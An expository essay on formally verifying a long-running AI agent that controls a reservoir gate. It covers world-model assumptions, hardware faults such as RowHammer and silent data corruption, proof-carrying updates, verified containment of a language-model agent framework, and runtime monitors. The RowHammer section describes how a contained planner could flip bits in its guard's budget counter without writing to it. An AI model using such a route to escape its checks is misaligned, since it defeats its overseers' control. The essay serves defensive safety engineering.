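The table shows how long the builders can guarantee the metre limit under various bounds, if the level starts exactly on target. The last column is for the best possible rule for this gate.

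| Largest hourly disturbance allowed by the model | Present rule | Best possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | For ever | For ever |
| 10 cm | For ever | For ever |
| 11 cm | 22 hours | 90 hours |
| 15 cm | 10 hours | 18 hours |
| 25 cm | 4 hours | 6 hours |

A useful bound must therefore be at least as large as the river's true maximum and no larger than ten centimetres. If the true maximum is 11 centimetres, no bound meets both conditions. The builders can then either use a sound model that is too weak to prove the metre limit or prove the limit from an unsound model.

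The same thing happens when a model allows for everything that people might do. If a pedestrian may step in front of a car at any distance and any moment, the only safe speed is zero. To let the car move, the modeller has to assume something about pedestrians, and a pedestrian may one day violate that assumption. The virus test is similarly too strict when it rejects useful gene therapies. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes to reduce these rejections by storing antibodies against as many of the suspect proteins as possible, so that laboratories would have to refuse only the sequences for which no antibody works. The paper acknowledges that this is beyond present capabilities.

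A more detailed model can sometimes avoid the choice. Return to the soaked ground that lets the river add 12 centimetres an hour, and suppose that such spells last at most six hours, with at least a day between them. A model without this information has to allow 12 centimetres in every hour, and the step check fails. If the state also records how long the present spell has lasted and how long ago the last one ended, the builders can prove that the level stays within 90 centimetres of the target:

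1. Before a spell, the deviation is at most 0.63 metres.
2. Six hours at 12 centimetres raise it to at most 1.2 − 0.57 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.897.
3. A day at no more than six centimetres an hour then brings it back to at most 0.6 + 0.297 × 0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.624, so the cycle can start again.

The new model rules out long spells and short gaps, which the old one allowed. This makes the guarantee useful, but the guarantee now also depends on two claims about the weather remaining true for 30 years.

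The dispute about advanced AI is largely about whether there are enough valuable tasks for which a model can be both sound and narrow enough to act on. The reservoir could be one, if it has a strong gate and a physical limit on the inflow. An assistant that talks to millions of people probably isn't, and neither side claims it is. They disagree more about the tasks in between. The proposal's defenders expect AI tools to help people write sound models for increasingly complicated systems, while Dickson expects AI to help mainly with proofs and to arrive too late to help with the models.

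### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to build such tools. The programme is backed by £59 million, according to ARIA's page about it, *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, first author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, launched the programme and is now its technical adviser. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, now directs it.

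ARIA's original plan in 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies its outputs first. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to produce software and other systems that come with proofs.

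ARIA has dropped two parts of its original plan. It had intended to fund specialised AI systems that would use its modelling and proof tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools themselves. It later cancelled a planned second round of funding for "cyber-physical" applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and made cybersecurity its first priority. The first-round projects, including one on mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their scheduled end.

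ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, so they aren't evidence that its researchers found physical systems impossible to model. Dalrymple also mentioned that results arrive faster in information technology. Still, the programme ends in late 2027, and the changes make it less likely to produce a proved controller for something like a reservoir by then. Ammann's thesis mentions water operations only as an example of a possible application. In its most recent call for projects, open until 1 July 2026, ARIA asked for teams to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them.

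The tools may nevertheless help with world models. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme therefore funds work on software that shows people hidden assumptions and counterexamples. At the reservoir, such software could show the builders a run in which the river adds 11 centimetres an hour for 23 hours, and a hydrologist could judge whether a real storm might do that.

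## Hardware and sensor assumptions

The reservoir proof relies on assumptions about the equipment as well as on the world model's description of the river. The equation x′ = 0.9x + w is correct only if the sensor reports the true level, the processor computes a tenth of the deviation without error, the memory keeps what the agent stores, the clock starts each step on the hour, and the gate moves as instructed.

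A hardware fault is a step that the transition relation leaves out. For example, the guard on chemical releases compares a stored total u with the 3,000 kg budget. If u is 2,990, the agent may release only ten more kilograms. But if a fault flips the bit of u that stands for 2,048 from 1 to 0, the stored total falls to 942, and the guard lets the agent release another 2,058 kg. The proof does not cover this step because no instruction in the program can lower u.

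### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its developers have proved that its C code does what a formal specification says. For some processors, they have extended the proof to the compiled machine code, so users of those versions needn't trust the compiler. They have also proved security properties, including confidentiality. The seL4 project warns that not every property is available on every platform. Where the proofs apply, they rule out whole classes of mistakes, such as buffer overflows and arithmetic exceptions.

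The reservoir's builders could run an unproved planner and the proved guard as separate programs on this kernel, which would stop the planner from overwriting u. They would then have to accept the kernel's trusted base, meaning everything that must work as assumed for the proof to apply and that the proof does not itself check. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists it:

- Assembly code: About 340 lines on ARM processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
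- Boot code: About 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it into the right initial state.
- Caches and address translation: The code that manages these parts of the processor works, and they don't change what the kernel does.
- Virtual memory: The developers worked out by hand which conditions the kernel must meet for its own memory accesses to behave normally. They proved those conditions but may have missed one.
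- Direct memory access: Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either absent or well behaved.
- Hardware: The machine works as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions.
- Side channels: The model includes every channel through which information can leak. Only the confidentiality proof needs this.

The boot code matters because it must establish the start obligation. Researchers could in principle prove this code correct, and the seL4 team did so for an earlier version. But the team accepts that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. For example, if a cosmic ray changes the memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply.

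The project's developers know that the side-channel assumption is false. Programs on the same processor share its caches, so one program can affect how long another's memory accesses take, and an attacker can use these timings to learn secrets. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks showed this was possible on widely used processors. CSIRO's *Crisis*, from the group then developing seL4, adds that someone who breaks confidentiality may be able to break integrity too. At the reservoir, for example, an attacker who learned an operator's password could send commands to the gate.

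Software alone can't always close these leaks. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that the kernel must be able to divide each shared part of the processor between programs, or clear it before switching from one program to another. Researchers who tested x86 and Arm processors found that they lacked instructions for clearing some of these parts, so some leaks could not be closed. A proof of protection therefore depends on a new contract between hardware and software. Sison's group and ETH Zürich have since built the missing features into an experimental processor, but this doesn't protect the computer already installed in the dam.

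Sison also describes a gap between the kernel's formal specification and its manual. The manual tells programmers what to expect when they call the kernel, but nobody has yet fully proved that the specification implies those descriptions. A proof about the reservoir agent would rely on them whenever the agent asked the kernel to wait for a message. Sison reports that proofs for some important cases are almost complete.

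### Memory that changes without a write

RowHammer, which researchers disclosed in 2014, undermines the assumption that memory keeps its contents. Main memory stores bits as electrical charge in rows of cells and refreshes the charge at regular intervals. *JENGA* (2026) explains that activating one row more than a certain number of times between two refreshes can flip bits in neighbouring rows.

The planner could therefore change the guard's stored total by reading its own memory very often, without writing to the guard's memory. The kernel would still have enforced its access rules correctly. According to a copy of seL4's security policy, RowHammer may violate the assumption of incorruptible memory, which is described there as "quite fundamental to the proofs".

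Newer memory is not safer in this respect. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) demonstrated another disturbance effect in 220 chips from all three major manufacturers. The shortest time to the first flipped bit was up to five times shorter in newer chips. *ScaleDisturb* (2026) also found that newer chips tend to be more vulnerable to the access pattern it studied. So replacing a broken memory module in year 15 with a current model may make the proof's assumption less likely to hold.

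*JENGA* describes attacks that exploit some countermeasures to make a program's running time unpredictable. The reservoir agent has an hour for each decision, so it could probably tolerate the delays, but a controller that must act every millisecond might not.

### Silent data corruption

A processor can also compute a wrong result and carry on without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) traces one case at Facebook, now Meta, where files went missing from a database. One core of one processor computed 1.1⁵² correctly but returned 0 as the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which should be 156, and the machine's error logs showed no errors. The software used this kind of calculation to find file sizes, and skipped files whose size came out as zero.

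Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors with faults of this kind. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar rate at Google, a few faulty cores per several thousand machines.

More recent estimates also put the share of chips that silently corrupt data at about one in a thousand. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, at least ten times the industry's target, and that about 1,000 of those 5,000 silently corrupt data. On one type of server, a few days of testing before use caught only 12% of the defective machines. Among processors known to corrupt data, the median processor produced one wrong output in about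 1,200 hours of testing.

These faults are hard to reproduce. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, found that a defective chip can give different answers for the same instruction and inputs, depending on what it did just before. Of the 100 defective servers they analysed, only one failed in tests that repeated a single instruction. A formal model of a processor usually assumes that the result of an addition depends only on the two numbers, but on these chips it also depends on electrical conditions that the model's state does not include.

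A safety proof for a learned controller also assumes that the neural network's weights stay unchanged, because the proof applies only to those particular weights. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run at Meta in which 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers traced this to one faulty machine. In a run on about 32,000 graphics processors, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, all from seven machines. If a weight in an installed controller were corrupted, the proof would still be correct for the original network but would not cover the one in use.

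For a single reservoir, a one in 1,000 chance of a bad chip would use up a tenth of the town's 1% allowance. However, data centres test their chips continually and replace the bad ones, and few of their chips stay in service for 30 years, so the figures provide little evidence about how often old chips go bad.

The harm also depends on where the fault occurs. If the inflow stays within its bound, the level stays within 0.6 metres of the target. In an hour, the gate can change the level by at most 0.10 metres and the river by at most 0.06, so one wrong gate command can increase the deviation to at most 0.76 metres before the agent starts to correct it. A wrong value of u does not correct itself, because the guard uses it in every later decision.

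### A sensor that drifts

Sensors often become less accurate gradually. Let e be the sensor's error, so that the agent reads x + e and removes a tenth of that. The next deviation is

x′ = x − 0.1(x + e) + w = 0.9x − 0.1e + w.

If |x| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.06, then

|x′| ≤ 0.96 + 0.1|e|,

which is at most 1 if |e| ≤ 0.4. The metre limit is therefore inductive even with a sensor that is wrong by 40 centimetres, because only a tenth of the error enters the level each hour.

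If the error grows by two centimetres a year from zero, it reaches 40 centimetres after 20 years, ten years before the agent retires. A more precise condition shows how the guarantee weakens until then. With t in years since installation,

|x| ≤ 0.6 + 0.02t

is inductive, and its right side reaches one metre when t = 20.

By year 30 the sensor is wrong by 60 centimetres. If it reads too low, the true level is usually about 60 centimetres too high, because the agent keeps the reading near the target. From there, 11 hours of inflow at the full six centimetres raise the level past the metre limit, even though the inflow never exceeds its assumed bound.

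The operators would see nothing unusual. Let y = x + e be the reading. Over an hour the error hardly changes, so

y′ = x′ + e = 0.9y + w.

The readings follow the same equation that the true level would follow with a perfect sensor. If the operators compute the river's effect, w, from successive readings, as they might to detect heavier storms, they get the correct value. To discover the drift, they need an independent measurement, such as a reading from a marked post in the water.

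Sensor error uses up the same four-centimetre margin as heavier storms. If storms grow by 1% a year and the sensor drifts by two centimetres a year, the step check fails after about 15 years, instead of 51 with an accurate sensor. A slow clock can use up the whole margin too, because the river can add ten centimetres between decisions if the agent acts only every 100 minutes.

Maintenance can keep the error within a fixed bound. If a technician recalibrates the sensor to within two centimetres every five years, the error never exceeds 12 centimetres, and |x| ≤ 0.72 is inductive as long as the recalibrations continue.

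### Faults inside the proof

With the recalibration schedule, the model allows sensor error within limits. Provers can allow other faults by adding them to the transition relation. They can't add every conceivable fault, because if any bit may flip at any moment, the system can reach every state of its memory and almost no useful condition is inductive. They therefore need a fault model, which states what kinds of fault can occur and how many.

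Suppose the builders install three computers that run the same program from the same starting state. Each works out a gate command, and a voter passes on the command that at least two of them agree on. This is triple modular redundancy. Let f be the number of faulty computers. The invariant is

if f has never exceeded 1, then all healthy computers hold the same correct state.

The healthy computers agree at the start. At each step they receive the same inputs and run the same instructions, so they still agree afterwards. If at most one computer is faulty, at least two healthy ones remain to outvote it. The proof now covers anything the faulty computer does, however many of its bits are wrong. In exchange, the builders must assume that two computers are never faulty at once, that the healthy ones get identical inputs, and that the voter works.

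Three level sensors need a slightly different rule, because healthy sensors rarely give exactly the same reading. The agent can use the middle reading. If one sensor is faulty, the middle reading either comes from a healthy sensor or lies between the two healthy readings, so its error is no larger than the larger of their errors. The 40-centimetre tolerance then has to hold only for the two healthy sensors.

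How long the assumption f ≤ 1 must hold depends on the type of fault. A computer with a flipped bit can recover by copying the state that the other two agree on. If the computers do this every hour, the builders need to assume only that no two of them suffer such a fault in the same hour. A burnt-out chip is a permanent fault that lasts until someone replaces the computer, so for such faults the assumption must hold for the whole period between repairs.

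Error-correcting memory works on the same principle at a smaller scale. It stores extra bits with each word of data, and the simplest common form can correct one wrong bit per word. A process called scrubbing reads through the memory and repairs errors before a second one occurs in the same word. *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) estimates that, in one unfavourable case, read disturbance can cause an uncorrectable error as often as every 623 hours (26 days), and that more frequent scrubbing lowers the risk.

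A limit of one wrong bit can also be unrealistic. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated faults in the circuits of a data-centre graphics processor, and fewer than 40% of the resulting bit-flip events changed just one bit. Memory errors also increasingly come in clusters, and *Cerberus* (2026) concludes that error correction for advanced memory must handle up to 16 wrong bits together. Voting between whole computers avoids this problem, since it doesn't matter how a faulty computer is wrong.

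### Thirty years without repairs

Suppose each computer has a constant 1% annual rate of permanent failure and the three fail independently. If p is the probability that one computer fails between repairs, the probability that at least two of the three do so is

3p² − 2p³.

The table shows the chance that the system loses its working majority within 30 years, assuming that each repair visit replaces every faulty computer.

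| Arrangement | Chance of failure in 30 years |
|---|---|
| One computer, no repairs | 25.9% |
| Three computers, no repairs | 16.7% |
| Five computers, no repairs | 11.3% |
| Three computers, repairs every five years | 4.1% |
| Three computers, repairs every year | 0.9% |

Only the arrangement with annual repairs meets the town's 1% limit. Extra computers help much less than regular repairs, because without repairs the faults add up for the whole 30 years. Voting also hides the first fault, so the crew has to check each computer even when the gate is working properly.

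Ageing makes the case without repairs worse. Vavelidou and colleagues explain that physical processes in transistors wear chips out, and that designers leave margins of voltage and speed to prevent the resulting errors. Those margins are meant for an expected lifetime. Dixit and colleagues note that the whole chip starts to wear out beyond its rated life, at about the time manufacturers' support typically ends. If wear raises each computer's chance of failing within 30 years to 60%, three unrepaired computers have a 65% chance of losing their majority, so the town would be better off with one.

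According to *Cerberus*, permanent and intermittent memory faults from wear and manufacturing variation are becoming a bigger problem than transient errors. Copying the correct state back into faulty memory doesn't repair it. Data centres deal with permanent faults by replacing parts, but an agent left alone at a dam has nobody to do this. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report that hardware in its AI clusters failed at a rate of 2–5% a month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor.

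Common causes are a separate threat because they can raise f from 0 to 3 in one step. Lightning can destroy all three computers, and a design fault affects most or all chips in a batch. Identical software can fail in every unit at once, as it did in both of Ariane 5's inertial units and could have done in all the Boeing 787's generator controllers. Three sensors of the same model may all drift two centimetres a year in the same direction, and the middle reading then drifts with them.

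If 5% of each computer's failures come from events that disable all three, these events occur at a rate of 0.05% a year, which adds up to a 1.5% chance over 30 years. That alone exceeds the town's limit, and more frequent repairs can't reduce it, because a single event disables all three computers at once.

The builders can reduce the shared risk by using processors from different makers, sensors that work on different principles, and separate buildings and power supplies. They can also stagger replacements so that the three computers are never the same age. But they can seldom measure how much risk remains, because events that disable everything at once are rare. Any bound on how often such events happen rests on little data, as does a bound on rare floods based on 40 years of river records.

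## Changes to the agent's own code

Over 30 years, people will deliberately change the agent's behaviour to correct a mistake, retrain a neural network on newer weather records or add something the town wants, and a capable agent may rewrite parts of its own program. A proof covers the transition relation of one particular controller. Each of these changes creates a new relation, which the old proof doesn't cover.

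Suppose an engineer wants to reduce wear on the gate motor and installs an update that removes 5% of the deviation each hour instead of 10%. The next deviation is then x′ = 0.95x + w. If |x| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.06, we get only

|x′| ≤ 0.95 + 0.06 = 1.01,

so the old invariant fails by one centimetre. A cleverer invariant wouldn't help, because the metre limit is no longer true. If the level starts ten centimetres high and the river adds six centimetres every hour, the level passes the limit in the 34th hour. An update that removed 6% would have passed the check, since 0.94 + 0.06 = 1.

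In ordinary weather, the 5% update keeps the level close to the target, and the gate moves less than before. In a trial of a few months, the update would probably look like an improvement.

The start obligation must also be checked again. A new version starts in whatever state the old one left, so its initial states are all those in which the changeover might happen. If the installation resets u (the total of chemicals released so far) to zero, the budget guarantee is lost, even though the new version's code never lowers u.

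### Remote Agent

NASA encountered this problem early with Remote Agent, an AI program that controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft during an experiment in May 1999. Its Executive component carried out plans by running many tasks at once. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes two analyses of the Executive, one from 1997 and one from the days after it failed in space.

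In 1997, the researchers translated part of the Executive by hand from about 3,000 lines of Lisp into a 500-line model. They checked it with SPIN, a model checker that explores every state a finite model can reach. A search that finds no unsafe state has in effect computed R, the set of reachable states, which is an inductive invariant of the model. This search found five errors. The paper's abstract calls all five concurrency errors, which appear only when tasks interleave in an unexpected order, but the main text describes one as a harmless inefficiency.

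One of the errors was in a task that checked for inconsistencies whenever something on the spacecraft changed. Before going to sleep, the task compared counters to tell whether anything new had happened while it was working. If nothing had, it slept until the next event. But an event could arrive after the comparison but before the task slept, and the task would miss it. The researchers suggested putting the comparison and the decision to sleep into a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks can't interrupt.

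Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999. The next morning, its operators noticed that it had not carried out a command. Two tasks in the Executive were asleep, each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. The cause was the same mistake, a comparison followed by a sleep with no critical section around them, in a part of the program written after the 1997 analysis ended. More than 300 hours of system tests had missed it because it did harm only if an event arrived between the comparison and the sleep.

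Havelund and several colleagues then tried to find the error without being told where it was. They received the code on a Friday morning and had found the deadlock with their model checker by Sunday morning. Some of them had recognised the pattern from 1997, so they could focus on a small fragment of the code and simplify it in about two hours. The original model had taken about 12 person-weeks. That effort helps to explain why nobody repeated the analysis as the program grew, although Havelund and colleagues also point out that the original analysis was meant to evaluate the method rather than to approve the software for flight.

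The 1997 analysis would not have been a full proof even if SPIN had found no errors, because the researchers simplified the program informally, without showing that every error in the Lisp code would also appear in the model.

Engineers wrote a patch for the flight error, but the mission team decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again. That was reasonable for an experiment that needed only six more hours, but an agent that will run for 30 years has far more chances to encounter an unlikely coincidence.

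### Freezing the code

The simplest remedy is to allow no changes. The builders verify the controller once, store its code in memory that the agent can't write to, and never replace it. The proof then never needs updating for code changes, though the river and the hardware can still change so that the model no longer describes them accurately.

Freezing the program text isn't enough if the agent also stores data that affects its later actions, such as notes to itself or network weights that it keeps adjusting. The builders must either freeze this data too or treat it as part of the state, in which case the proof has to cover every value it can take.

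Mistakes in a frozen agent's code can't be fixed. If Boeing had been unable to replace the software in the 787's generator control units, airlines would have had to keep switching off the power at least every 120 days for as long as the aircraft flew. A frozen agent also can't adapt to new requirements. If the town asks in year 10 for the level to be kept within half a metre, the present rule can't do it, even though a different rule could with the same gate.

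### Requiring a proof with each change

The builders could instead allow any change that arrives with a proof. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed this for operating-system kernels that have to run programs from untrusted sources. They called the method proof-carrying code. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, gave a fuller account in 1997, with theorems about why it is sound. It works as follows:

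1. The owner of the machine publishes a safety policy, which states what a program may do and under what conditions.
2. The author of a program writes a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The owner's machine works out from the program which formula the proof has to establish, and checks that the proof establishes it.
4. If the check succeeds, the machine runs the program as often as it likes, with no further checks.

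The machine derives the formula itself, so an author can't pass the check with a valid proof of an easier claim. If someone alters the program or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe. The owner doesn't need to know who wrote the program, which Necula regarded as an advantage over digital signatures, because trustworthy people also make mistakes.

The author does most of the work. Checking a proof is quick, and a simple version of Necula's checker is only a couple of pages of code. Finding a proof can be very hard, mainly because the author has to supply an invariant for every loop. Necula's early successes were small programs, including a group of packet filters, which select the network messages an application receives. These filters contained no loops, and they ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in an interpreted language, whose memory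 accesses the system had to check during every run.

At the reservoir, the policy could require every version of the agent to choose a change u in the water level such that

|x + u| ≤ 0.94 whenever |x| ≤ 1.

The river adds at most 0.06, so any version that obeys this policy preserves the one-metre limit. The program that installs updates would reject the 5% version, which can leave |x + u| at 0.95, and accept a 6% version.

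To see that this protects the reservoir through any number of updates, let the state include the version now in use, and consider the condition

|x| ≤ 1, and the present version obeys the policy.

An hour of operation preserves the first part of the condition because the second part is true, and it preserves the second part because it doesn't change the version. An update preserves the first part because it doesn't move the water, and the second because the installer has checked a proof. The whole condition is therefore inductive, whether people or the agent write the updates. This works only if all versions preserve the same condition. Otherwise, a version that is safe only within half a metre of the target could take over when the level is 60 centimetres away from it.

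Each change requires new verification work. If the controller is a neural network, every retraining calls for another check like those described earlier for fixed networks. The old version can keep controlling the reservoir during the check. But if storms already exceed the policy's figure of 0.06, a newly proved version guarantees no more than the old one.

### Proving the surrounding software

The guard on chemical releases suggests another remedy. It keeps the agent within its budget whatever the agent tries to do, so the builders can replace the agent without changing the proof. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this idea to a whole framework, the ordinary software that receives a language model's decisions and carries them out. The paper verifies the central loop of PocketFlow, a minimalist framework, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.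 In PocketFlow, an agent is a graph of processing steps, and the action chosen at each step determines the next step.

The proof covers every sequence of actions that the interface allows. In the Dafny source, the language model is a procedure with no body. The verifier has only the procedure's return type, which is one of four kinds of action with their details filled in, so it must prove that the policy holds for every possible result. The proof doesn't depend on the model's training or intentions, so it still applies if the owners install a more capable model, provided the new model uses the same interface.

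The policy lets the agent read only files inside its workspace, use only tools on an approved list, and take only a fixed number of steps. When the agent requests anything else, the framework produces an event with no effect.

Moon and Varshney don't prove all this directly about the detailed model of the framework. They first write a simpler specification and prove that it obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. They then show that the detailed model refines the specification, which involves three conditions:

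- Start: the initial states of the two models correspond.
- Step: whenever the detailed model takes a step from a state that corresponds to a state of the specification, the specification can take a matching step, with the same action, a corresponding event and a corresponding next state.
- Safety: if the specification's step obeys the policy, so does the matching step of the detailed model.

They prove that the detailed model then obeys the policy at every step, whatever the AI chooses. As with a sound world model, every run of the detailed model has a counterpart in the specification, and here the counterpart has the same actions. Each step of the counterpart obeys the policy, so by the safety condition each step of the original run does too.

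The proof is about events in a model. To apply it to a running agent, Moon and Varshney assume "effect exclusivity", meaning that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the proved interface and appears in the model as an event. The proof doesn't check this assumption, so it belongs to the trusted base, along with the policy, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and a small piece of code that turns the language model's output into an action. Moon and Varshney also recommend running the framework inside conventional isolation.

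Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. In four runs on two example agents, Dafny accepted every final proof and took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to check each path through an agent. The models used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (word fragments) per run. This is little work compared with 12 person-weeks, though PocketFlow is also a very small framework. Moon and Varshney leave interfaces with dozens of kinds of action to future work.

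One of the accepted specifications required every recorded tool call to be on the approved list, but its model of the agent never recorded any calls, so the requirement was always met. Neither Dafny nor three automatic tests of the specification's quality detected this serious gap. A model of the reservoir in which chemical releases never increased u would have the same defect, because u ≤ 3,000 would pass every check without restricting any release.

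The policy for PocketFlow concerns only the agent's own actions, so the framework can always comply by refusing. At the reservoir, refusing isn't enough to protect the metre limit, so the surrounding software needs a safe action to take instead. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) explicitly requires control envelopes, the proved rules that Teuber and colleagues used for neural networks, to permit at least one action in every state of the invariant.

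The tool works out the rules from a sketch that lists the possible actions and the equations of motion. For a train that must stop before a certain point, it finds a rule like the one for the braking vehicle. The train may always brake, but it may accelerate only if it would still have room to stop after a full control cycle.

For the reservoir, the builders could put a filter between the agent and the gate. The filter passes on the agent's choice u if |x + u| ≤ 0.94, and otherwise removes a tenth of the deviation, which is always safe when the level is within a metre of target. The town could then install the 5% update without a new proof. The filter would replace the agent's choice only when the level was more than 98.9 centimetres from target, so the motor would still get nearly all the benefit of the gentler rule.

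The filter guarantees only the metre limit, so a badly trained agent could hold the level 90 centimetres above target for 30 years without triggering it. The filter also has to stay as it is, or change only with a proof. A sensible arrangement for the reservoir would let the builders replace the planner freely, require a proof with every change to the filter, and freeze the short program that checks those proofs.

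### Rice's theorem and self-modification

Some researchers think no arrangement of this kind can work for a sufficiently general AI. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in a preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it does.

In 1953, Henry Rice published a theorem about properties that depend only on what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. Gumbau Mezquita applies this theorem to a rule Φ that turns each program into its next version. The property is that a program and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe. He assumes that the effect of Φ depends only on what a program computes, that Φ makes at least one safe program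 unsafe, and that a program that never gives any output is unsafe and has an unsafe next version. Under these assumptions, some programs have the property and others lack it, so no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

He concludes from this that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if we know the present one is. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ produces a version that can answer only for the input 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The general question is undecidable in this example only because we may not know whether the present version is safe.

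For some rules of self-modification, no algorithm can always predict whether the next version will be safe. Suppose a program is safe if it answers on input 0, and each new version treats every input n as the old one treated n + 1. The next version is then safe exactly when the present one answers on input 1. Knowing that the present version answers on input 0 doesn't settle whether it also answers on input 1.

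An installer that requires proofs only has to check whether the document it receives is a valid proof that the proposed version satisfies the policy, and a proof checker can always do that in finite time. If the proof is not valid, the installer keeps the old version. It will reject some safe changes, which Rice's theorem makes unavoidable, but it won't accept an unsafe one as long as the checker and the policy are correct. With such an installer, no change turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so one of the assumptions behind Gumbau Mezquita's theorem is false.

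A single proof can also cover an agent that never stops changing. Suppose version n of the reservoir agent removes a fraction 0.06 + 0.04/n of the deviation each hour. Every version behaves differently, but each removes at least 6%, so the calculation 0.94 + 0.06 = 1 applies to all of them.

Gumbau Mezquita discusses proof-carrying code and objects that it blocks legitimate actions whose proofs are too long. This is correct, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent proof system of sufficient strength leaves some true claims about programs with no proof of any length. How much this limits an agent depends on which changes it tries to make. Whoever writes a change can often choose a design that is easy to prove safe, or add a run-time check that simplifies the proof, as Necula suggested. Gumbau Mezquita's preprint also assumes that the system halts during each check, but the old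 version can keep running.

Another of its theorems states that a changing system can fool any bounded verifier that accepts correct evidence. These verifiers only observe a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, so the theorem is about testing, and it is consistent with the Boeing counter example. It does not apply to a checker that reads the code and a proof. The step check for the reservoir, for example, covers all of the infinitely many levels within a metre of the target.

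Gumbau Mezquita argues that one AI can't solve the problem by supervising another, because an adequate supervisor would have to be as general as the AI it supervises, would also modify itself, and so would need its own supervisor. Proof-carrying code avoids this regress by making the agent find the proof. This may take great ingenuity, but following the proof takes none, so the checker can be a couple of pages of code that remain unchanged for 30 years.

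## Checking the assumptions while the agent runs

The river, the equipment or a later version of the code may one day violate an assumption of the reservoir proof. A runtime monitor can detect some of these violations by comparing what happens each hour with what the model permits. If something happens that the model doesn't permit, the monitor can switch control of the gate to a backup controller, a simpler program with its own proof.

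### Deriving the check from the proof

An alarm that sounds when the level passes the metre limit comes too late. Monitoring the invariant is little better. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out in *ModelPlex* that once a system has left its invariant, the proof no longer shows that the controller can keep it safe. The invariant can also still hold after the model has become false, for instance when a single oversized inflow arrives while the level is on target.

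Mitsch and Platzer therefore check steps instead of states. They start from a model with a finished safety proof and test, for each pair of successive observations, whether the model could have moved from the first to the second. Their example is a tank in which the water must stay below a level m. A controller sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds, and it may choose any value from −1 to (m − x)/ε, so that the tank can't overflow before the next decision. If the level goes from x to x⁺ in a time t, the monitor checks that

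- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,
- x⁺ = x + ft, and
- 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, with neither level below zero.

The theorem prover KeYmaera X automatically derives the conditions that the monitor checks. It tries to prove that the model can get from any first observation to any second one. This is false in general, and the inequalities left unproved become the monitor. The difficult reasoning is done before the system starts, so during operation the monitor only has to put numbers into the inequalities. It uses a form of arithmetic in which rounding errors can't turn a failed check into a pass.

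For the reservoir, the model has a step from x to x⁺ exactly when some permitted w explains the change, so the check is

|x⁺ − 0.9x| ≤ 0.06.

This is a model monitor, which checks a step after it happens. Mitsch and Platzer also derive controller monitors, which check each command before it takes effect, like the filter between the agent and the gate. Their prediction monitors check whether a command would still be safe if the next step differed from the model by a stated amount.

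### What a passed check guarantees

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted initial state and passes every check up to the nth observation, then the nth observed state is safe and satisfies the invariant. Each passed check shows that the observed change is a step of the model, so by induction the observations form a trace of the model, and the safety proof covers every state in that trace. The monitor in effect computes the history variable ok, which is true as long as the river has kept to its limit.

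This guarantee covers the past and the present. It extends to the next step only if that step also fits the model. It doesn't cover the time between observations unless the builders know how far the real system can depart from the model in that time.

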